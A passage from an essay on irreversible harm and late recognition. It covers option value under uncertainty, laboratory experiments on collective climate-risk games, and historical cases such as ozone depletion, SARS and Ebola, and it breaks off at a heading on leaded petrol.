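### The value of keeping options open

The town and the health authorities above knew they had something worth stopping. Often, though, people have to decide whether to do something potentially harmful before they learn how harmful it is. Arrow and Fisher analysed such decisions for cases where the harm would be permanent in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did the economist Claude Henry in the same year.

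Suppose a government can build on a wild valley now or later. Building now would bring in 3 million now and 10 million later, while building later would bring in only the 10 million. In either case, the later damage is equally likely to be nothing or 24 million, and nobody can restore the valley once it is built on.

| Choice | If damage is 0 | If damage is 24 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 13 | −11 | 1 |
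| Wait, learn the damage, then decide | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then decide | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building now is worth 1 million on average, so a government that ignored the chance to learn would build. If it waits and learns how much damage building would do, it can build only if building is harmless, which is worth 5 million on average. If it waits and learns nothing, building later would lose 2 million on average (10 minus 12), so it would leave the valley alone and gain nothing. Waiting is therefore better than building now only if the government will learn about the damage in the meantime.

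Economists call the value of such learning quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. People easily confuse two measures of this gain. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that quasi-option value is the value of learning if the government preserves the valley, here 5 − 0 = 5 million. A related measure, associated with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, is the net value of preserving the valley. Here that is 5 − 1 = 4 million, because the government gives up the 1 million it would have made by building now. The second figure is more useful to someone who has to choose today.

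The calculation uses simple averages, so the result doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. It does depend on the damage being permanent and on the government learning of it in time. If the government could restore the valley for less than 6 million, it would do better to build now and restore the valley if the damage turned out to be serious. If research had only some chance of revealing the damage before the later decision, waiting would be worth 5 million times that chance, so it would be better than building now only if the chance was above 20%. Building now would also be the better choice if it brought in more than 7 million at once, instead of 3 million.

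### When precaution is the irreversible choice

Waiting is the cautious choice in the valley, where it leaves things as they are, but when pollution is already happening, waiting lets it continue. The cautious choice is then to spend money on stopping the pollution, and that money may be impossible to get back.

Kolstad (1996) weighed these two considerations against each other in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. People who expect to learn more may want to emit less now in case the damage is permanent, but they may also want to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves unnecessary. If a power company fits filters to its chimneys and the smoke proves harmless, it can't resell them for another use.

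In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, the MIT economist Pindyck (1998) calls the money lost in this way a sunk cost and the permanent damage that early action avoids a "sunk benefit". His numerical example shows how strong the case for delay can be. Emissions of a pollutant run at 300,000 tons a year, and 2% of the accumulated stock disappears naturally each year. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year, but that figure may rise or fall unpredictably. An authority can end all emissions permanently for $2 billion.

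Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the authority should act as soon as the damage reaches $16 a ton. At $20, ending emissions would cost $2 billion and bring expected benefits of $2.5 billion, a net gain of $0.5 billion. But Pindyck calculates that the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion, so the authority should wait until the damage reaches $32 a ton, or about $60 if the damage were twice as volatile. Waiting helps because the damage may fall, in which case the authority will have saved the $2 billion.

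By Pindyck's formula, if the pollution were permanent, the authority should act at about $21 instead of $32. At $20, it should still wait a little.

Pindyck's example assumes that the authority can end emissions in any year for the same $2 billion. Delay adds to the stock of pollutant and so to the damage, but it is never too late to end emissions. If the authority could no longer end emissions after a certain date, or if the damage suddenly became much worse above a certain level of pollution, waiting would be worth less and could be a serious mistake.

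The example also treats the policy as all or nothing. In another version, Pindyck lets the authority cut emissions in steps as it learns more. With no uncertainty, it would immediately cut them from 300,000 tons to about 70,000, then gradually to zero. With more uncertainty, its first cut would be smaller. Starting with a smaller cut is a more sensible form of delay for most real policies, because the authority can take the cheapest and most clearly useful measures first.

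### When expecting to learn favours restraint

In 1980, Larry Epstein gave a general test for when people should hold back from a possibly harmful activity because they expect to know more soon. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) applies the test to a product that may be toxic. People consume it in two periods, the damage depends on how much has accumulated, and between the periods they learn something from research about how toxic it is.

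Epstein's test depends on how better research would change the harm that one more unit consumed today does to people later. People should consume less now if the research would raise that harm on average, and more if it would lower it. The test is correct but often hard to apply, because research could either raise or lower the harm from a pollutant that accumulates.

Gollier and colleagues trace this to two opposing effects. Research lets people adjust their later consumption to the real danger, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to sacrifice now. But their later welfare also depends more on what the research finds, which gives them a reason to cut consumption now, much as people save more when their future income is uncertain. Economists call the strength of this motive prudence and measure it separately from risk aversion, the dislike of uncertainty itself.

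Gollier and colleagues prove that the prospect of better research favours consuming less now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For the preferences that economists most often use, this means relative risk aversion must be below 1. Someone at exactly 1 would be indifferent to a bet with equal chances of doubling or halving her wealth. So the prospect of better research favours consuming less now for people who would gladly take that bet and more for people who would refuse it.

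This strange result concerns only how people should change their plans when they hear that research is under way. It doesn't mean that timid people should consume more of a suspect product than bold people do. It is also unclear whether real people fall above or below the threshold, because Gollier and colleagues report estimates of relative risk aversion from 0.1 to 100.

Permanence strengthens the case for restraint when the condition holds. Gollier and colleagues add the constraint that people can't remove the toxic stock faster than it decays naturally. In a numerical example with relative risk aversion of 0.5, the prospect of informative research cuts present consumption from 10 units to 4 without this constraint, and to less than 2 with it. With relative risk aversion of 2, the effects of permanence and expected research conflict, and the prospect of better research can raise or lower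 consumption depending on how informative the research will be.

The answer was much clearer for the government in the valley because it cared only about average gains and was simply choosing whether to keep an option or lose it. These models give the general claim that uncertainty calls for early precaution weaker support than its popularity suggests. But Gollier and colleagues assume that damage rises in proportion to the accumulated stock, so they leave out the sudden changes that people often fear most. Martimort and Guillouet study decisions made without knowing where a tipping point lies. They find that a limit fixed at the start can help when the tipping point is unlikely to come early, because decision-makers would otherwise increase the risky activity too quickly.

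### Waiting while a problem grows

None of these models includes a problem that doubles during the wait. To see what difference doubling makes, suppose the invasive plant covers 10 hectares and costs $1,000 a hectare to clear. Ecologists think there is an even chance that it is harmless, and they can find out in four years.

Clearing the plant now costs $10,000, and there is a 50% chance that the plant is harmless and the money is wasted. If the town waits for the study, the plant will cover 160 hectares and cost $160,000 to clear. The town will have to pay this only if the plant is harmful, so the average cost of waiting is $80,000. Clearing now is much cheaper on average, even though the town can't get the money back if the plant turns out to be harmless.

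If the plant is as likely to be harmful as not, waiting saves money only if the study takes less than one doubling time, which here is a year. For waiting to save money with a four-year study, the chance of harm would have to be below 1 in 16. The calculation assumes that the cost rises in proportion to the area. It leaves out any harm the plant does during the study, which would be another reason not to wait. If the plant doubled only every twenty years, the area would grow by about 15% during the four-year study, and the town would do better to wait for the results.

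Because the crews can clear at most 1,000 hectares, the outcome also depends on how far the plant has spread when the study begins. If it covered 10 hectares at the start, the ecologists would report while the crews could still remove it. If it covered 100, it would have spread to 1,600 by the time they reported, and the town's existing crews could no longer eradicate it.

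## Experiments on whether people act once they understand a danger

The town in the last calculation made good use of the facts it had. Real people may misread the facts, or understand them and still leave the cost to someone else. It is often hard to tell afterwards which happened. In a laboratory, an experimenter can separate the two by controlling what the volunteers know and who bears the cost.

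### Misjudging how a stock builds up

Most Americans regarded climate change as a serious risk, but many were content to put off cutting emissions. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) examined whether the way people think about accumulation could explain this. They gave 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a description, taken from an IPCC summary for policymakers, of how emissions, atmospheric carbon dioxide and temperature are related. They asked the students to imagine that the concentration of carbon dioxide rose gradually to about 8% above its 2000 level and levelled off by 2100. The students then sketched how much carbon dioxide the oceans and plants would remove each year, and what path emissions would have to follow for this to happen.

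The task requires no knowledge of climate science. The atmosphere works like a bathtub, where the water rises whenever more runs in than drains out. The students knew that emissions were roughly double the amount removed. Suppose 8 units go in each year and 4 come out. If people freeze emissions at 8, the amount in the atmosphere still grows by 4 units a year. It levels off only when emissions fall to 4, and shrinks only if they fall further.

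Most of the students (84%) drew paths that violated conservation of mass. Nearly two-thirds kept emissions above removal throughout and still expected the concentration to level off. They seem to have assumed that emissions should have the same shape as the concentration curve. Three-fifths of the students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and most of the others had trained in economics.

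The mistake makes waiting look safe. The concentration keeps growing until emissions have fallen a long way, so cuts take much longer to work than people expect. People who think the concentration rises and falls with emissions may believe they can wait until climate change begins to hurt, then cut emissions and get quick relief. Someone can accept that the problem exists, know its cause and still believe there are decades to spare.

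The students had the IPCC's own wording in front of them, so accurate information was not enough. In *Communicating Climate Change Risks in a Skeptical World* (2011), Sterman argued that poor communication had become a major obstacle, and that the IPCC would communicate better if it understood how its readers picture the climate. Starting with the bathtub comparison would be an obvious improvement. But the drawing task may exaggerate the problem, because a person can know that a bath will overflow and still be bad at turning one graph into another.

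### Overfishing with no competitors

People who share a fishery have a reason to overfish, because another boat can take whatever they leave in the sea. This is the tragedy of the commons, and it results from a conflict of interest rather than a mistake. In 1998, Erling Moxnes tested whether people would still overfish without that conflict. He asked 83 people, mostly from Norway's fisheries sector, to manage a simulated fish stock that nobody had fished before, and reported the experiment in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*. Each participant played alone and had exclusive rights to the fish.

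They still built fleets that were on average 60% too large, and they reduced the fish stock to an average of 15% below its best level. Since they had no competitors, they were harming only themselves. Moxnes thinks they probably misperceived feedback, meaning how their earlier decisions later affected them. For example, boats take time to build, so a manager who orders them while catches are good may receive them when the stock is already falling.

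These managers started with a fully stocked sea, but Moxnes also tested people who started with a crisis, in *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*. They set reindeer quotas for a district where earlier overgrazing had severely depleted the lichen that the animals eat. All of them allowed too much grazing. He attributed this mainly to static thinking, such as treating the pasture as a fixed supply when it needs time to regrow. People can prolong a problem even when they recognise it, want to solve it and have sole authority over it.

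Conflicts of interest still matter. *Tragedy, Property Rights, and the Commons*, which covers 800 species over more than 50 years, found that property rights lower the chance that a real fish stock collapses. Moxnes's results suggest that ownership removes conflicts of interest as a cause of overfishing but leaves another cause in place.

Failures caused by misperception are weaker evidence against the claim that humanity can solve a problem once it understands it. An optimist can say that these managers and the MIT students didn't fully understand their problem, and that better teaching would help. The claim faces a harder test when people understand the danger but would have to give something up to avoid it.

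### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, used a game to test whether people act on a danger they understand. Players in groups of six received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, each player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group's target was €120. If the group reached the target, everyone kept whatever they hadn't paid in. If it didn't, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the group, and they knew this chance from the start.

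About half of the groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90%. Nearly all failed when it was 50% or 10%.

Groups had less reason to pay when the risk was lower. A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group goes home with €20. In a group where nobody pays, each player keeps €40 unless the loss occurs, which is worth an average of €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. So on average the whole group does better to gamble at 10%, and it makes no difference at 50%. The danger is clearly worth preventing only at 90%, and even then half of the groups failed, although they knew the target, the deadline, the risk and the remedy.

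One reason is that each player can hope that the others will cover the shortfall. Communication may help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups of 3, 7 and 11 players did better when they had a minimal way to communicate. Unequal wealth complicates the bargaining. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that poorer players contribute a disproportionate share, and *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, where players started with between €20 and €60, also found that the burden was shared unfairly.

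### Known and uncertain thresholds

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to raise, but people facing a real danger often don't know how much effort will be enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the effect of this uncertainty. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 poker chips at €0.10 each and up to 10 more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group bought too few, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

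When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, 8 of 10 groups reached it. The other two each failed because one player broke a pledge. Another 10 groups had the same threshold but faced a loss that could be anything from €10 to €20. All of them succeeded, so uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm.

When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, groups bought 77 chips on average, about half of what they bought when it was certain. Nine of the ten groups bought too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The tenth had a 7% chance and also lost.

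The reason is that an expensive chip's value to its buyer depends on what the other players buy. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 15 chips each, making 135. The last player can complete the total with 10 cheap chips and 5 expensive ones, at a cost of €6. Those chips pay back €0.75 directly and save the player €15, so even a selfish player would buy them. But if the others buy nothing, one player can't reach 150 alone and does best to buy nothing too. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each player wants to contribute as long as enough others do.

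If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of disaster by only 1 in 100. This saves the buyer €0.15 on average, and the direct payment adds €0.05. The chip costs €1, so a selfish player won't buy it. But it is worth €0.20 to each of the ten players, or €2 in total, so they would all be better off if everyone bought as many as they could. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by leaving the buying to others, but everyone ends up worse off when they all do so.

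The calculation also predicts when uncertainty becomes too great. An extra expensive chip pays for itself if €15 divided by the width of the range, plus €0.05, is at least €1, so the range can be no more than 15.8 chips wide. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this by adding three narrower ranges and comparing them with two of the earlier versions.

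| Threshold, in chips | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Average bought by a group | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |

With a range of 145 to 155 chips, the six groups that weren't certain to escape still had a 30% to 80% chance of doing so. With a range only 10 chips wider, every group failed. The theory was wrong in one respect. It predicted that players in a prisoner's dilemma would buy nothing, but many bought their 10 cheap chips, though not enough for their groups to escape.

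These players understood the game. They had five practice rounds, and they knew that 200 chips would certainly be enough and that they could afford them. Those with the widest range proposed higher targets on average than players who knew the threshold, 166 chips against 152, but then 82% of them bought fewer than they had pledged. They knew the cause of the loss, its size and a remedy that would work, but they didn't use it. On a small scale, this counts against the simple solvability claim.

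More knowledge would have saved the groups that failed, since groups that knew the threshold usually succeeded, but the knowledge had to be very precise. Narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 didn't save a single group. Steady progress in research may therefore have little visible effect on whether people prevent a disaster until the research is nearly complete.

Climate scientists might narrow the range by detecting signs that a system is losing its stability (see *Threshold uncertainty and early warning signals*). Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that this will be enough. The signals may fail or give false alarms, and they arrive late, when people may have few options left besides adaptation and geoengineering. People may therefore become willing to act only when the time left is shorter than the response time.

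They put more hope in treaties that change what each country gains by acting. If countries that stay out of a treaty lose more from trade restrictions than they save by not contributing, joining is in their interest wherever the threshold is.

### Leaving something for later groups

In all these games, the people who fail to act suffer the loss themselves. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes a game in which the loss falls on later players. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20. If together they take 50 or less, the pool refills for the next five players, but they gain nothing themselves by holding back. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. After each group, there is an 80% chance that another will follow.

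Even so, when everyone chose individually, 68% of players held back, taking 10 units or fewer. But only 4 of the 18 pools that passed to a second group were still full, and none was full by the fourth group. Players in those later groups learned exactly what had happened, but they could do nothing about it because the chance to prevent it had passed before they joined the game.

Hauser and colleagues then had the five players vote on an amount, and gave each player the middle (median) of the five votes. All 20 pools survived until their games ended.

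Voting made such a difference because it kept a single greedy player from emptying the pool. Suppose that moderate players take exactly 10 units and greedy ones take more. Without a vote, the pool survives only if nobody is greedy. If 68% of people are moderate, a random group of five has only about a 15% chance of meeting that condition. Under the voting rule, three moderate players are enough, and the chance of having at least three is about 81%. Voting also made people more moderate, presumably because they no longer feared that someone else would waste their sacrifice. The share who asked for 10 or less rose to 88%, which raises the chance of a moderate majority to almost 99%.

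The vote had to bind all five players to work. In another version, three players each took the median of their three votes, while the other two chose their own amounts. If the three took 10 units each, the other two could still empty the pool by taking more than 20 between them. In simulations based on the players' choices, only 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% under the full one.

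Hauser later found that voting also sustained cooperation in a version with ambiguous tipping points. This is encouraging after Barrett and Dannenberg's results, because it suggests that a binding rule can make up for some of the missing knowledge. But voting still depends on a majority who care about the people who come next, since a selfish majority would vote to empty the pool.

### From volunteers to governments

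In these group games, poker chips take effect as soon as someone buys them, whereas a real remedy needs research, negotiation and construction. The games can therefore show whether people are willing to respond, but not how long the response would take.

The stakes were also small. Hauser's players could earn at most $1 on top of a 50-cent fee, and Barrett and Dannenberg's stood to lose €15. The results may overstate how much people cooperate when more is at stake, since people may be more generous with a dollar than with a tenth of their income. They may also understate it, since people may give a €15 loss less thought than a government gives a treaty. Hauser and colleagues cite evidence that people recruited online are about as cooperative as laboratory volunteers playing for roughly ten times as much, but even those larger stakes would only pay for a meal.

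Many of the volunteers were students, which probably matters less for the results on misperception than for those on bargaining. Moxnes found the same kind of misperception among people who worked in fisheries. But a negotiator, unlike a student buying poker chips, has to satisfy voters and industries at home, has expert advisers, and can threaten other countries with trade restrictions.

The binding vote is the hardest result to apply to agreements between countries, because no authority can bind governments as a government can bind its citizens. Levin and colleagues listed this lack of authority as a feature of super wicked problems. Hauser and colleagues compare the Kyoto Protocol to their partial vote. It may be more promising to let smaller groups make their own agreements than to rely on a single global one, which the political economist Elinor Ostrom called a polycentric approach.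 *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* tested this approach with student volunteers, and the results favoured it.

A laboratory session also shows little about what people would learn over decades. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on Milinski's experiment, told the news agency IPS that groups that failed could get better at reaching the target if they played again. That would help with recurring problems, such as setting annual fishing quotas, but not with problems where the first failure is permanent.

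Hauser and colleagues point out that later generations may also be richer and have better technology, which would make it more reasonable to leave some of the work to them. But people know some of those who will come after them, whereas the players in the experiment were leaving money to strangers. Hauser and colleagues expect that people would leave more to their own families.

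## Problems solved after late recognition

Unlike the laboratory games, historical cases have real stakes and a record of how long people took to respond. In five of the six cases below, people recognised a problem after it had done serious harm and still reversed or contained it. The sixth is the year 2000 computer fault, where people disagree about how large the problem was. The reasons people still had time to act differ from case to case.

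| Case | Onset | First warning | Recognition | Effective action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | 1930s; Antarctic hole from about 1980 | 1974 | 1985 | 1987 treaty, stronger from 1990 | Slow recovery, with decades to go |
| SARS | November 2002 | February 2003 | March 2003 | March to June 2003 | Contained in July 2003 |
| Ebola in West Africa | December 2013 | March 2014 | August 2014 | From September 2014 | Ended in 2016 |
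| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1920s | 1970s | 1970s to 2021 | No longer on sale for cars |
| California condor | 19th century | 1890 | 1967 | 1982 to 1987 | From 22 birds to more than 500 |
| Year 2000 fault | 1960s | 1971 | Mid-1990s | About 1996 to 1999 | Few serious failures |

The recognition dates are the most debatable, because different governments accepted the same problem years apart.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

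Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. About 90% of it lies between 10 and 50 kilometres up, mostly in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans from the 1930s, partly because they were stable.

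Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, explained why the stability of CFCs was dangerous. The British scientist James Lovelock had found that the air contained roughly as much of one CFC as manufacturers had ever made. In 1973, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, tried to work out where it would end up. Most gases leave the lower atmosphere because sunlight breaks them apart, rain washes them out or they oxidise, but none of this happens to CFCs, so the molecules drift for decades. Eventually they rise to 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine atoms.

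A chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O3) in two steps:

Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

The chlorine atom first takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving an ordinary oxygen molecule. A free oxygen atom, which might have formed new ozone, then takes the oxygen from the chlorine, and the chlorine can react with ozone again. Rowland estimated that each chlorine atom destroyed about 100,000 ozone molecules, at a time when about a million tons of CFCs entered the air every year.

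A molecule of one common CFC lasts about 50 years in the air on average, and a molecule of another lasts about 102. If people stopped all emissions, the amount of the second CFC in the air would take about 71 years to fall by half.

### From the 1974 warning to the 1987 treaty

Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974 and called for a boycott of CFC spray cans. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, by Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, describes a boycott so successful that companies introduced replacements before governments acted. The United States, Canada, Sweden, Norway and several other countries then banned or restricted the sprays. Total emissions stopped growing in 1975 but stayed level until 1984, because producers found new customers in industries such as electronics.

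Level emissions were not enough, because more CFCs still entered the air each year than left it. Most of the MIT students missed this same principle in the drawing task. By Rowland's figures, the concentration of one CFC in the northern hemisphere rose from 70 parts per trillion in 1971 to 170 in 1979 and 250 in 1987.

Meanwhile, official concern faded. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%. That year the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi reported unusually low ozone over an Antarctic station, and few people noticed. In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had dropped below 200 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, from 300–320 in the 1960s.

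Satellite data soon showed that the loss extended across the continent. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* lists the lowest ozone level measured each year: 194 units in 1979, 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985. So the hole was deepening quickly while people were still discovering it.

The 1974 calculations did not predict the Antarctic ozone hole because they included only reactions between gases. Over Antarctica, a ring of winter winds called the polar vortex traps air that becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Most chlorine there is bound in compounds that do not destroy ozone, but reactions on the cloud particles release it. When sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine destroys much of the ozone within weeks.

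In September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments had recognized the problem but did not yet fully understand it, and scientists were still flying research aircraft into the ozone hole to confirm its cause. The first version of the treaty was too weak, because chlorine would have kept building up even at half the emissions. Governments tightened it from 1990, and rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996.

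### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO), reports that they have since fallen by about a third relative to their level before the ozone hole. It also cites the 2022 assessment by the WMO and the UN Environment Programme, which projects that if countries keep their current policies, ozone will return to 1980 values by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

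More recent estimates put the ozone layer's recovery later. In September, Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reported research suggesting that space debris and emissions of certain industrial chemicals could delay recovery by up to a decade. In November, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported that researchers estimate the Antarctic hole will recover "by the 2070s". The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency.

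Factories use the industrial chemicals as raw materials for other products. The treaty exempts them because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape into the air and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found emissions well above what negotiators had assumed. Governments can end the exemption, but someone first had to measure the emissions, which happened almost forty years after the treaty.

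A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was among the five or so weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, attributes the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually strong polar vortex. NASA ozone specialist Paul Newman told reporters that this hole, which covered 10.5 million square miles at its peak, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000, a modest improvement over a quarter of a century.

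The ozone layer will probably recover, but someone born in southern Chile in 1985 will be 81 in 2066. For that person, the damage is irreversible in the sense used here.

### A world without the treaty, and a world with bromine

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) let production of ozone-depleting substances grow by 3% a year in a model that combined atmospheric chemistry with climate. In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The polar holes lasted all year. In the 2050s, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere collapsed because the air there had become cold enough for the kind of chemistry that causes the Antarctic hole. By 2060, sunburn-causing radiation in summer had more than doubled at northern middle latitudes.

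This is not a forecast, since people would hardly have kept making more CFCs for decades as their sunburn got worse. But a ban in the 2050s would have come far too late to protect anyone then alive, because the gases already in the air would have lasted for generations. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and Andersen and colleagues cite estimates that the treaty will have avoided 0.5 to 1.0 °C of warming by the middle of this century, compared with similar uncontrolled growth.

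Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 chemistry prize with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that the damage would have been worse if industry had developed similar compounds with bromine instead of chlorine. Atom for atom, bromine is almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone. The compounds that lock up chlorine are fairly stable, but their bromine equivalents break up easily in sunlight, so bromine stays active even without Antarctic clouds. Crutzen thought people would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause or had the instruments to measure it. Since nobody had considered what chlorine or bromine would do to the stratosphere before the 1970s, he concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

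Chlorine was the more likely basis for a large industry because it is much more abundant and cheaper than bromine. But the companies that chose it knew nothing about its effect on ozone, and the cheaper chemical could just as well have been the more harmful one. Crutzen's example supports the careful claim about lateness, because the chance to prevent the damage could have passed before anyone knew about the danger. It doesn't show that the damage would have been permanent, because sunlight continually makes new ozone and the layer would have recovered after the bromine cleared. People would still have had to live through the decades before it recovered.

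### How late the ozone response was

By 1985 the Antarctic ozone hole had already formed, so recognition was late by the rule used here. There was still time, probably decades, to prevent the global losses in Newman's simulation.

At the time of the 1974 warning, CFC concentrations were well below their level in 1979, when the hole was just beginning to appear. If countries had ended all uses of CFCs within a few years of the warning, they would probably have kept the hole small or avoided it. Still, it seems fairer to say that people had a good warning in 1974 and recognised the problem in 1985 than that they knew in time and only partly acted. Recognition requires a rough idea of a problem's size, and official estimates of the eventual ozone loss were shrinking until the hole was found.

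The early warning still shortened the response. By 1985, companies had replaced CFCs in many sprays, scientists had worked on the problem for a decade, and governments were already negotiating, having agreed on a framework convention in Vienna that March, two months before Farman's paper appeared. This is largely why a treaty took only two more years. The boycotts and bans had also limited the damage. With growth of even 3% a year, emissions would have risen by about a third between 1975 and 1985.

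The structure of the industry also helped, because a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. Negotiators could reach all of these companies, and the largest expected to sell the substitutes. In 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Spray cans could use other gases or a simple pump, and refrigerators could run on related chemicals that did much less harm to ozone, so few households had to change how they lived.

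The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, the kind of incentive Barrett and Dannenberg recommend after their poker-chip experiments. Richer countries paid for poorer ones to switch, and still do. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the next three years.

The ozone case is good evidence that people can reverse global damage after noticing it late, but weaker evidence about problems with millions of producers or no cheap substitute.

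### SARS in 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) began in southern China in November 2002. Chinese officials told the World Health Organization (WHO) about it in February 2003, by which time they had counted about 300 cases. Later that month a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong stayed one night at a hotel in Hong Kong. Other guests caught the disease and carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March.

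There was no vaccine or effective drug for SARS in 2003. Health workers isolated patients, traced their contacts and quarantined people who might have been infected. Beijing had hidden most of its cases until April, when the central government dismissed the city's mayor and the health minister. The city then built a 1,000-bed hospital in about a week. On 5 July the WHO declared the outbreak contained, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths.

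These methods worked because SARS patients pass on little virus before they have symptoms (a low θ). But the work had to be exact. Toronto's hospitals relaxed their precautions in May, when they thought the outbreak was over, and an undetected cluster on one ward started a second wave.

SARS is a clear counterexample to the claim that a problem recognized late can't be solved. The disease had reached several countries before most of the world had heard of it, but people eliminated it from the human population within four months of the global alert. Much of this success was due to the biology of the virus, which rarely spread from people who felt well. The related virus that causes COVID-19 spreads readily from such people, and the methods that stopped SARS failed to contain it.

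### Ebola in West Africa, 2014 to 2016

The first known patient was a small boy in a Guinean village, who died in December 2013. Local doctors did not suspect Ebola, which had never caused a known outbreak in the region. Laboratories identified it in March 2014, when the WHO reported 49 cases. Within days, the charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the outbreak unprecedented, and in June it said the outbreak was out of control. The WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when nearly 1,800 cases had been reported. In the four and a half months between the first report and the declaration, the number of reported cases doubled about five times.

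In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that, if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million cases after correcting for underreporting (Meltzer et al., 2014). It also estimated that each month's delay in a full response would roughly triple the peak number of new cases per day. The outbreak would end, it projected, if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or in homes where they infected few others, and if families buried the dead safely.

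By late January the two countries had reported about 19,000 cases. The whole epidemic, including Guinea, reached about 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths before it ended in 2016.

The calculation overestimated partly because it assumed that people would go on behaving as before, but Liberians stopped washing and touching the bodies of the dead, kept sick relatives apart and reported new cases. In many districts the outbreak had also grown more slowly than a constant doubling time implies. Liberia's outbreak was already shrinking when most of the foreign aid arrived, and the 11 treatment units that American troops helped to build there treated only 28 Ebola patients in total.

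Ebola patients generally become infectious only when they fall ill, so isolation could still work after thousands of cases. Good preparation greatly reduced the harm. When a sick traveller brought the disease to Lagos in July 2014, Nigerian officials used an emergency centre and staff from their polio programme to trace nearly 900 contacts, and stopped the outbreak at 20 cases. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had far fewer health workers and no such system ready.

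### Leaded petrol

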